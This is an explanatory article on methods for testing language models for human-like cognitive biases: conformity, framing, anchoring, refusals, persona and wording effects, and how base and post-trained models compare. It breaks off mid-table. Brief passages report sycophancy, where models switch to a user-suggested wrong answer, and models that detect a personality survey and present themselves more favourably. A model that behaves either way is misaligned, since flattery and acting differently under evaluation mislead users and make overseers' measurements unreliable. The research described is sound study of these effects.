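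The label may also work as an instruction. A model told that it is in "the Asch conformity experiment" could conform because of the word "conformity", even if it had learned nothing about Asch. Bose proposes testing this with wrong labels, for example by announcing an anchoring study before the conformity task. Another option is to call the task "an experiment by Solomon Asch", which identifies the study without naming the expected behaviour.

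PsyAgentBench's results come from questions a model can easily answer alone. CogMir's models also rarely followed a unanimous group on such questions, though some did when the answer was uncertain. PsyAgentBench therefore does not show that models need a label to conform when they are unsure.

The framing test gave a similar result. In the classic version, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble with the same average outcome. People tend to choose the certain outcome when the question describes it as 200 people saved, and the gamble when the question describes the same certain outcome as 400 deaths. The score is the share who choose the certain outcome in the first case minus the share who choose it in the second.

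When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain outcome 99.4% of the time if the options were described as lives saved and 37.5% of the time if they were described as deaths. This difference of 0.62 is close to the human difference of 0.50, and a tester who used only this prompt might conclude that the model shares the bias. In the blind condition, the model almost always chose the certain outcome with either wording.

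The framing effect was larger for the invented scenario (0.79) than for the disease scenario, which counts against the model having repeated published percentages. The model may still have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and take risks when they are described as losses. The comparison is also weak because each version used only one scenario, and the invented one might have produced a larger effect for an unrelated reason.

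### Effects that depend on what the model knows

Anchoring did not depend on the label. For general-knowledge quantities, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned, and the anchor had no effect. For invented quantities, such as figures for a made-up commodity, its estimate was nearly the same as the anchor. Relying on the anchor could be sensible there, since it was the only number available. People usually fall between these extremes because they often have partial knowledge. Testing a model in the same situation requires quantities it has only partly learned. A tester could find these by asking for each quantity repeatedly without an anchor and keeping those where the answers vary moderately.

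The four anchoring scores in the table average 0.49, the same as the human baseline, although the model behaved unlike people in every condition. The four conformity scores average 0.31, close to the human 0.37, although the model never conformed without the label. Bose had planned to give each test a single score for how well it matched human results, but dropped this because it hid these differences. For the same reason, testers should report each condition separately.

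People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already invested in it. The sunk-cost test showed almost no such effect in gpt-oss-120B. Mentioning the earlier investment changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points in all twelve conditions. But the prompt also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, so the model could find the right answer in the prompt, as with the gambler's question in CogMir. A stronger test would make the prospects balanced enough that the model continued about half the time when the prompt did not mention an investment, leaving room for the share to rise.

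Bose tested the Llama models only on conformity, so the results of the other four main tests come from a single model. Every run used the same provider and a temperature of 0.7. The study is more useful for showing what its comparisons can reveal than for describing language models in general.

### Refusals as missing data

The fifth test was the minimal-group experiment, in which people join groups on trivial grounds, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, and then split points between members of both groups. The score is the points given to the person's own group minus the points given to the other group, divided by the total. People score about 0.35.

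gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points at all. The table shows how often, in percent:

| Condition | No persona | Warm persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, blind | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Textbook groups, named | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented groups, blind | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Invented groups, named | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Without a persona, naming the experiment made the model refuse more often for the textbook groups and less often for the invented ones. With either persona, the model rarely refused. The scores therefore come from different selections of trials. If the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have favoured its own group, the scores will make it look fairer than it is.

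A tester can calculate how much this might matter by replacing every refusal with the most extreme possible answer. If a share r of the trials ended in refusal and the remaining trials had an average score of f, the average over all trials must lie between

(1 − r) × f − r and (1 − r) × f + r

For the textbook groups in the named condition, the average score was between 0.215 and 0.248 without a persona and with the warm one, and about 0.08 with the sceptical one. Applying the formula gives these ranges:

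| Persona prompt | Share refused | Possible average over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | −0.07 to 0.43 |
| Warm | 2.5% | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| Sceptical | 1.9% | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Refusals cannot explain why the model favoured its own group more with the warm persona than with the sceptical one, because the ranges for the two personas do not overlap. Without a persona, the range is wide enough to include zero favouritism. The extreme answers are unlikely, but the data cannot rule them out.

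Bose's software at first marked refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with a straight apostrophe, while the model wrote curly ones. Anyone running such a test should read a sample of the answers marked unreadable before discarding them.

### When the persona decides every answer

One of the two failed tests concerned reciprocity. A scripted agent either did the model an unrequested favour or did not, then asked it to make a sacrifice. If the model reciprocates, it should agree more often after the favour.

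The model always agreed with the warm persona and almost never agreed with the sceptical one, with or without the favour. The difference between the two conditions was therefore about zero for both personas, but this is not evidence that the model lacks reciprocity, because the persona prompt had already settled the answer. Without a persona, the model agreed 1.23 times as often after a favour as without one on the textbook task with the label, but 0.77 times as often on the invented task without the label.

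Someone who "values group harmony highly" would go along with a group, so a persona prompt with that wording comes close to telling the model to conform. The sceptical persona, described as comfortable with disagreement, eliminated conformity in all three models, but they may have followed that description as an instruction rather than taken on a sceptical personality.

The same sentence had a less obvious effect on framing, where there was no group to disagree with. When the prompt named the experiment, the sentence reversed the bias on the textbook scenario from 0.62 to −0.32. Adding a persona can therefore change a result in ways the tester did not intend. It is safer to run the test without a persona first, and then to keep words that describe the measured behaviour out of any persona that is added.

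### Copies of one model are not a population

The other failed test concerned the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. In PsyAgentBench, the model stated a preference and estimated how many other respondents, all further samples from the same model, shared it. The estimates were between 3.8 and 18.5 percentage points too low, the opposite of the human effect.

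Whether a model shows the false-consensus effect depends on the population used for comparison, so the tester should use a fixed group of real respondents. In an invented example, 90 of 100 copies of a model prefer tea to coffee, and the model estimates that 75% of respondents do. That estimate is 15 points too low compared with the copies. If only 55% of people prefer tea, the same estimate is 20 points too high compared with people, as the false-consensus effect predicts.

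A model's repeated answers also vary less than the answers of different people. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 the same personality questionnaire 20 times. GPT-5's scores for agreeableness, the trait of being kind and cooperative, had a standard deviation of 0.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.72 in people. Changing the temperature or the reasoning effort affected the spread of the scores but hardly changed their averages.

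Prompting a model to simulate different survey respondents may not solve this. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared simulated respondents from six models with real Americans who took two surveys. None of the models reproduced how the real respondents' sets of answers differed from one another. A simulated sample can therefore have realistic averages but still be a poor substitute for a human group in any test that depends on disagreement.

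### Sampling error and wording

Asking one question 1,000 times gives a precise result for that wording but doesn't show whether other wordings would give the same result. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, similarly distinguishes statistical from systematic uncertainty in tests of AI. Statistical uncertainty comes from a limited number of answers, so it falls as the tester collects more. Systematic uncertainty comes from hidden biases in the test's design, and more answers to the same prompt do not reduce it.

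Wording alone can change a model's answers considerably. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* compared several versions of one prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Ratings from the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 percentage points. Turning verbs into nouns moved the ratings by 16.5 points, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3.2, which could be due to chance.

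Pagliaro (2026) used paired control and treatment prompts to separate variation due to wording from sampling error for eleven biases in eight models. According to Bose, the variation due to wording was larger for most of the biases. Many effects were significant in an analysis of individual answers but not in a stricter one that compared results across wordings.

For example, suppose a tester words the question about lending Sam a pen in five ways. The favour changes the average rating by 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.5 points, for a mean of 0.4. Each wording has 200 answers per condition, with a standard deviation of 2. If the tester pools all the answers, the standard error is 2 × √(2/1000) = 0.09, and the effect looks certain. If the tester treats the five differences as five data points, the standard error is 0.20. The effect is then two standard errors from zero, but with only five wordings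 it has to be 2.78 standard errors away to be significant at the usual 5% level. The model raised its ratings on average across these five wordings, but the tester can't be confident that it would with others.

The remedy is to spread the same number of answers over more wordings. With V wordings and n answers per condition for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√[(w² + 2s²/n) / V]

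where w is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings, and s is the standard deviation of the ratings within one condition and wording. The table assumes that w = 0.5 and s = 2, and that the tester can afford 1,000 answers per condition.

| Wordings | Answers per condition for each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.11 |

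Using 1,000 wordings with one answer each would reduce the standard error a little further, but the tester could no longer tell whether a difference between two wordings came from the wording or from random variation in the model's answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single answer per prompt may therefore overestimate the prompt's influence. It recommends sampling repeatedly and using a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation comes from the prompt, from differences between language models and from random sampling. For simulated surveys, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test designed to give stable results across equivalent wordings.

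### Looking good in a questionnaire

People often describe themselves more favourably than is accurate, a tendency called social desirability bias. It is a particular problem for research on prosocial behaviour because people generally approve of kindness and generosity.

Models have a similar tendency, and its size depends on how many questions they see at once. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, starting a new conversation for each batch. As the batch size increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale. Its score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across all five traits, the average shift was 1.2 human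 standard deviations.

This is enough to change how GPT-4 compares with people. The human average for agreeableness was 3.66 in the study that tested GPT-5. By that standard, GPT-4 is as agreeable as the average person when asked one question at a time, but about one standard deviation more agreeable when asked 20 at once. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questionnaires, but the batch size clearly matters. GPT-5's score of 4.27 could also depend on how the questions were presented.

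Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models inferring that someone is evaluating them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy from only five questions. Earlier answers could instead have caused the shift, because a model that answers 20 questions in one reply has them in its context window when it chooses later answers. Sunkavalli's graders showed a stronger halo effect for much the same reason. But when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was taking a personality survey, its scores shifted about as much on single questions as in batches of five, which earlier answers cannot explain.

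Rewriting every statement to mean the opposite reduced the shift from about 1.2 human standard deviations to 0.54. If the shift had been just a habit of agreeing with statements, this rewriting would have reversed it. Paraphrasing the questions, changing their order and varying the temperature made little difference.

The larger and newer models tended to shift more. Increasing the number of questions from 1 to 10 shifted Llama 3 by 0.98 human standard deviations and Llama 2 by 0.18. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so a tester should measure the shift again in a current model.

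Malberg and colleagues measure social desirability differently, by having the model mark statements about itself as true or false. They adapted this from questionnaires for people, which include statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." Hardly anyone can truthfully agree with this, so people who do are probably describing themselves too favourably. But a chat model might admit every mistake that users point out, and then agreeing would be accurate. The tester therefore has to compare the model's answer with its behaviour, for instance by correcting its mistakes in 100 conversations and counting how often it admits them.

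Social desirability can distort some measures more than others. If it raises ratings equally in the treatment and control conditions, the bias score doesn't change, unless some ratings are already at the top of the scale. But it can inflate a measure that has no control condition, such as the share of points a model says it would give away. For such measures, the tester should ask each question in a separate conversation and compare the answers with what the model does when it can actually share something.

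### Running the checks on a favour

Suppose the average rating on the question about lending Sam a pen, which uses a scale from 1 to 11, is 0.5 points higher after the favour than in the control condition, where both candidates fill in a form. The table lists the checks in the order a tester should run them, with invented examples of possible failures.

| Check | What to do | Example of a failure |
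|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing answers | Count refusals and unreadable answers in each condition | The model refuses 2% of the time in the control condition and 20% after the favour |
| 2. Room to move | Remove any persona prompt and look at the spread of the ratings | Nearly every rating is 11 in both conditions |
| 3. Understanding | Ask in a separate conversation who helped whom | The model often answers that Sam lent the pen |
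| 4. Label | Compare blind prompts with ones that name the Ben Franklin effect | The difference is 0.0 when blind and 1.0 when named |
| 5. Content | Replace the interview and the pen with an invented scene | The difference falls from 0.5 to 0.0 |
| 6. Wording | Repeat the question in at least ten wordings | The differences range from −0.8 to 1.6 |
| 7. Number of questions | Ask for one rating per prompt, then for 20 | The difference is 0.1 alone and 0.9 in a batch |

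The first three checks need only a few dozen answers, and a failure in any of them makes the later results hard to interpret. For example, if the model refuses mainly when the favour seems unfair to it, the remaining ratings will be too high in every later comparison. The label check comes next because a tester who finds no effect in the blind condition can skip running many wordings.

The model may recognise the experiment even from the blind prompt. After the main test, the tester can show the prompt to the model in a new conversation and ask which study it resembles. If the model names the Ben Franklin effect, the invented scene becomes more important. It might be set in a fictional port where traders need a wax token to enter the market, and Sam borrows the model's spare one. The prompt has to explain what the token is for, so that lending it is clearly a favour. If the effect disappears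 in this scene, the tester should also try several ordinary scenes that don't involve a pen, because the port scene may have confused the model.

In the last check, the tester needs to look at each condition as well as the difference between them. If asking more questions raises ratings from 6 to 7 in the control condition and from 6.5 to 7.5 after the favour, the model has become more positive about everyone, but the favour still adds 0.5 points. The bias score is then sound, but the ratings themselves are a poor guide to how warmly the model would respond to Sam if asked only once.

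## Comparing models before and after post-training to find where a bias comes from

A bias that passes all of these checks could have come from the text the model learned to predict or from the post-training that turned it into an assistant. The simplest way to investigate is to give the same test to a chat model and its base model. If the base model scores 0.02 and the chat model 0.40, post-training seems to have created the bias.

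Comparing a model before and after post-training shows that post-training changed the answers, but not where the tendency came from. Base models continue text and may follow a question with more questions, so a base model can score near zero because it didn't answer the questions. A single pair also can't show whether the same post-training would have given another base model the same bias. Suppose the first model scored 0.40 after post-training, and the same post-training raised a second base model's score only from 0.02 to 0.05. The gap between 0.40 and 0.05 must then come from the base models.

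### Instruction tuning and three classic biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, argued that instruction tuning can create cognitive biases or strengthen existing ones. They tested three biases, including the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure gain. Its control prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, to 80% and 100%, so the $3,000 becomes certain. In the decoy effect, people choosing between phones A and B become more likely to choose B when a shop adds a third phone that is worse than B in every way but better than A in some way. For both effects, the bias score is the share of answers that choose the favoured option ($3,000 or phone B) in the treatment condition minus the share in the control condition.

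The third was belief bias. Its score compares the model's accuracy in judging arguments where believability points to the right answer with its accuracy in judging arguments that use made-up words.

| Bias | GPT-3, base | GPT-3, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
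| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The tuned model scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the increases could be due to chance (T5's on the certainty effect and Mistral's on the cheaper decoy). In the one exception, the tuned T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so its score had no room to rise. The tuned GPT-3 in the table, which had both instruction tuning and training on human preferences, scored 0.67 on the certainty effect. An earlier version with only instruction tuning scored 0.24, which suggests that preference training can strengthen a bias further, but OpenAI has not published exactly how the versions differ.

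The testers also had to score base and tuned models differently. The tuned models wrote their answers. The base models often failed to answer, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers and chose the one that the question had raised most:

score(answer) = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | "Answer:")

Suppose a base model gives "Option B" a probability of 3% after the bare word "Answer:" and 6% after the full question, while "Option A" goes from 1% to 4%. The question doubles B's probability but quadruples A's, so A counts as the model's answer. This correction is meant to remove a habitual preference for one option. In the decoy test, however, the GPT-3 base model still chose the last option almost every time, so its negative scores there reflect the order of the options. When the researchers tried the correction on some tuned models, it hardly changed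 the results.

Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the prompt format. Itzhak and colleagues showed the models a few unrelated choices, such as a white or a black shirt, before the real question. With these examples, the Mistral base model's score on the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The base model needed no further training to show the bias, so it may already have had the tendency. The other base models' scores stayed low, so the format does not explain the whole pattern. The researchers left open whether the biases came from pretraining, tuning or both.

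Post-training does not always strengthen biases. Kraishan points out that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models faded in ChatGPT. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of post-training on each bias separately.

### A chat model's preference for inaction

Adding a third model to the comparison can narrow down which part of post-training matters. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chat models favour inaction (omission bias) and tend to answer "no" (yes–no bias) in moral dilemmas. According to Dolan, their fourth study then compared the Llama 3.1 base model, its chat version and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed both biases strongly.

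Centaur had also been trained further, so further training alone does not produce these biases. Something in the chat training seems to be responsible. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had "induced the biases". The abstract says more cautiously that they "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot applications.

The caution is reasonable because all three models belong to one family. Meta's chat training also combines several stages, which this comparison does not separate. A base model that answered "yes" and "no" at random would show neither bias, so a tester should check that the model's answers depend on the dilemma. Chat training also doesn't affect every model equally, since the chat models that Lee and colleagues tested differed widely in omission bias.

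### Hints that change a model's answer

Comparisons across more families show how large the difference between base and chat models can be. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of base and chat models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that C is probably right, a wrongly answered example, or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly without the cue but changed to the suggested wrong answer with it.

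| Model | Changed answers, base | Changed answers, chat (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

In four families, the base model hardly ever changed its answer in response to the cue. These figures are counts rather than rates, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue had fewer chances to change a correct answer. A base model that always chose the same letter would never change its answer. Reporting each base model's number of correct answers without the cue would make the counts easier to interpret.

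Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may have learned to behave like an assistant from that text, although Gupta and colleagues could not test this. Such a model has already been trained on assistant-style text before post-training, so comparing it before and after post-training does not show how a model behaves without that text. The same problem arises with Olmo 3, whose midtraining included instruction data.

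A cue may also have influenced a base model even when the count is low. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, with the wrong answer stated as a plain fact instead of a user's opinion. The parts of the network that carry a stated opinion to the answer already existed before post-training. In the chat version, the ten strongest parts had more than twice as much effect on average (0.116, compared with 0.051 in the base model).

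These two results are compatible, because a cue can influence a model without changing its answer. Suppose a base model prefers the right answer to the suggested one by 2 points of log probability. A cue that shifts this preference by 1 point toward the suggested answer leaves the model's answer unchanged. If post-training increases the shift to 2.3 points, the answer changes, and a tester who counts only changed answers will miss that the base model already had a weaker form of the bias.

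### Cross-tuning two base models

Comparing one base model with its post-trained version varies every part of post-training at once while keeping the base model the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues addressed this with cross-tuning, which means they fine-tuned each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets.

They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the models and their instruction data are public, and because tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. OLMo's usual dataset is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single request and answer. The experiment then went as follows:

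1. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset, which gives four combinations.
2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for twelve models in all. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters added for tuning.
3. They tested every model for 32 biases, using the 30 tests by Malberg and colleagues as well as tests for the certainty effect and for belief bias on valid arguments.
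4. They listed each model's 32 bias scores in a bias vector, (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂), and checked whether the vectors were more similar among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

Because fully tuning twelve models would have been expensive, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. As a check, they required the retrained models to achieve at least 85% of the improvement that the original tuning had produced on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

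Three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seeds, but they scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight. A researcher who had trained only the second copy would have reported a large effect in the opposite direction from the human one. Most comparisons of a base model with its chat version use a single training run, so they could mislead in the same way.

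### How similar are models with the same base?

To compare the two ways of grouping the models, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart. At 0, a model is no closer to its own group than to the other one.

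The researchers calculated the scores twice, once from the bias vectors and once from 6,000 scores per model, which came from 30 tests with 200 scenarios each. They also used a program to divide the models into two groups based only on the bias scores.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
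| By the program | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model gives the higher score in both columns and does at least as well as the program. With 32 scores, only the base model makes a statistically significant difference. With 6,000 scores, the instruction data does too, so it had a smaller but detectable effect.

All these values are low. A silhouette of 0.104 means that the two groups overlap heavily. On average, two models with the same base were 1.18 apart, about 11% closer than two models with different bases (1.33). Knowing a new model's base would therefore help only a little in predicting its whole set of scores.

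But a low silhouette can hide large differences in a few biases. Suppose two base models lead to scores that differ by 0.3 on five biases and not at all on the other 27, and every score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two models with the same base are then typically

√(32 × 2 × 0.15²) = 1.20

apart. For two with different bases, the distance is √(1.44 + 5 × 0.3²), or 1.37. The silhouette is only about 0.13, because the random variation in all 32 scores outweighs the five real differences.

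The label "pretraining" also covers differences in architecture and size between OLMo and T5, not just the text they learned from. To reduce this problem, the researchers also tested six models that other groups had made by fully tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which are much more alike in design. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, but six models are too few for a significance test because they can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best grouping would turn up by chance one time in ten.

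### What "planted in pretraining" means

Average scores over the three seeds show that individual biases behave quite differently:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
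| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it, depends less on the base model. Training OLMo on different instruction data changed its endowment effect score by 0.40.

The halo effect depends on the combination of pretrained model and instruction data. Its average score is 0.16 higher in OLMo than in T5, and only 0.04 higher with Tulu-2 than with Flan. The 0.04 averages two opposite differences, since OLMo scored 0.19 higher with Tulu-2 than with Flan, while T5 scored 0.11 lower. Confirmation bias shows little effect to explain, since the researchers treat any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

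Neither base model showed belief bias on valid arguments before tuning, but the original tuning took OLMo's score to −0.32 and T5's to 0.50. Tuning moved both scores a long way, while the base model determined the direction. "Planted in pretraining", in the study's title, therefore means that the base model shapes the pattern of biases that appears after tuning, even if the base model's own answers aren't biased.

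This also explains how both papers by Itzhak and colleagues can be right. Consider two invented base models, neither of which shows a bias before tuning:

| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning on dataset 1 | After tuning on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Tuning causes the bias, but the base model alone determines how strong it is in the tuned model. A tester can see the effect of tuning by comparing each model before and after it, and the effect of the base model by comparing the four tuned models with each other.

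The experiment may underestimate the influence of instruction data, because its models were tuned more lightly than the originals. T5 retrained on Flan scored only 0.10 on belief bias, compared with 0.50 for the original model. The original OLMo scored −0.01 on the endowment effect, but the version retrained on the same dataset scored further from zero, at −0.55. Across all the biases, the correlation between original and retrained scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the retrained scores account for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the original scores.

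Cross-tuning has also been limited to instruction data. Neither dataset includes the comparisons between preferred and rejected responses used in preference training, the stage at which Nguyen's OLMo model began to favour harmless tasks in its coin flips. The chat version of Llama that Cheung and colleagues tested had also gone through preference training. Its bias toward inaction may have arisen at that stage, and if so, swapping instruction data would not reveal the source.

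### Stereotypes during pretraining

If developers publish copies of a model saved throughout its training, testers can look for when a bias appears. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 such copies for social stereotypes. They used pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype, for example by calling a nation's people lazy instead of diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

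In OLMo 2 1B, the stereotype score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during post-training. Stereotypes whose words often occurred together in the pretraining text also tended to be stronger in the model. This is good evidence that stereotypes come from pretraining.

Yahia and colleagues also compared models that differ only in their pretraining text, which Itzhak and colleagues had considered too expensive. Twenty-five models with one billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text, mostly had similar patterns of stereotypes. In one series, the models were trained on two collections mixed in different proportions, and they preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61% to 63% of pairs. If many collections of human text contain much the same stereotypes, replacing one with another will not remove them.

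These findings may not carry over to cognitive biases. A stereotype is an association between words, which researchers can measure in any model from the probability it assigns to a sentence. A framing effect or a response to a favour appears only when the model makes a choice. When Yahia and colleagues tried a question-and-answer test, model versions from before midtraining often gave no valid answer, even after five examples. Sentence probabilities can also miss some effects of post-training, because a chat model may still assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence that it refuses to endorse in conversation.

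### Playing a game and predicting human play

Another way to study post-training is to test whether it makes a model better or worse at predicting people's behavior. A model may be generous when it plays the dictator game itself, always giving away half its points, but it should still predict that people give 28% on average. If it predicted that everyone gives half, it would be describing what people approve of rather than what they do.

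Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their chat versions as predictors of 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Each model read the rules and the history of a game up to a person's decision. The researchers then took the probabilities of the possible next words and calculated, for example,

p = p("accept") / [p("accept") + p("reject")]

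In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated more strongly with the human decisions won the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or in which both predicted poorly.

| Decisions | Base model wins | Chat model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
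| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won by 213 to 22 in repeated games. Format can't explain their lead, because they still won about five times as often as the chat models when both models in a pair received plain text, and when both received the chat format. But the chat models won in single-round games and in lotteries. They also won in the first round of the repeated games (by 61 to 32 in bargaining, for instance) and fell behind from the second round on.

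Shapira and colleagues explain this with the effect of preference training. In theory, reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its base gives each response x the probability

p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where r is the reward and a smaller β lets the model move further from its base. Suppose a base model predicts that a player whose partner has just defected will cooperate 40% of the time. If raters give cooperation a reward 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the odds of cooperation become (0.4/0.6) × e², or 4.9 to 1. The new model predicts cooperation 83% of the time. Retaliation is common among people but less likely to win approval, so the trained model underestimates it. In a first round there is nothing to retaliate against, and this distortion does less harm.

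However, the argument uses "normative" to mean both what raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and what game theory recommends. In one-shot games, chat models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to defect, the opposite of what raters' approval would encourage. The chat models did better there too, by 57 to 14. Familiarity may explain this better, since textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, and the researchers acknowledge that possibility.

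Correlation also ignores a constant error. If people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations, a model that predicts 50%, 70% and 90% has a perfect correlation with their behavior, even though it overestimates cooperation by 30 percentage points in each situation. The results therefore do not show whether post-training makes models overestimate how generous people are.

### A growing gap in newer models

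*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The researchers scored each model with the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to a participant's actual response.

Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families nearly always predicted people less well than their base models did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, but they appeared in every domain and were largest in reasoning and language.

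In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew with each generation:

| Generation | Average gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap comes from changes in post-training, at least in this family. A human-like tendency in an old chat model is therefore weak evidence that a new one has it.

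Post-training may make a model's answers more uniform than people's, but that does not seem to be the full explanation. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tested how well models estimate human views, found that post-trained models' answers varied much less than base models' answers and were also further from the human answer on average. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse at naming the option a participant chose. This accuracy would have stayed the same if the models had only become more certain of the same choices.

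Post-training doesn't have to reduce the fit to human behaviour, because its effect depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, which was trained on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments outside its training data, where the difference was 0.28 standard deviations.

### Why the two studies disagree about simple choices

Binz and colleagues report that post-training lowers fit in every domain, including economic games and risky choices, but Shapira and colleagues report that post-training improves predictions in one-shot games and lotteries. The two studies share some data, because Psych-201 includes one-shot games from the same research project.

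Part of the conflict may come from the measures. In this invented example, two models predict how many people will choose option A in three problems:

| People who choose A | Base model's prediction | Chat model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 5% |
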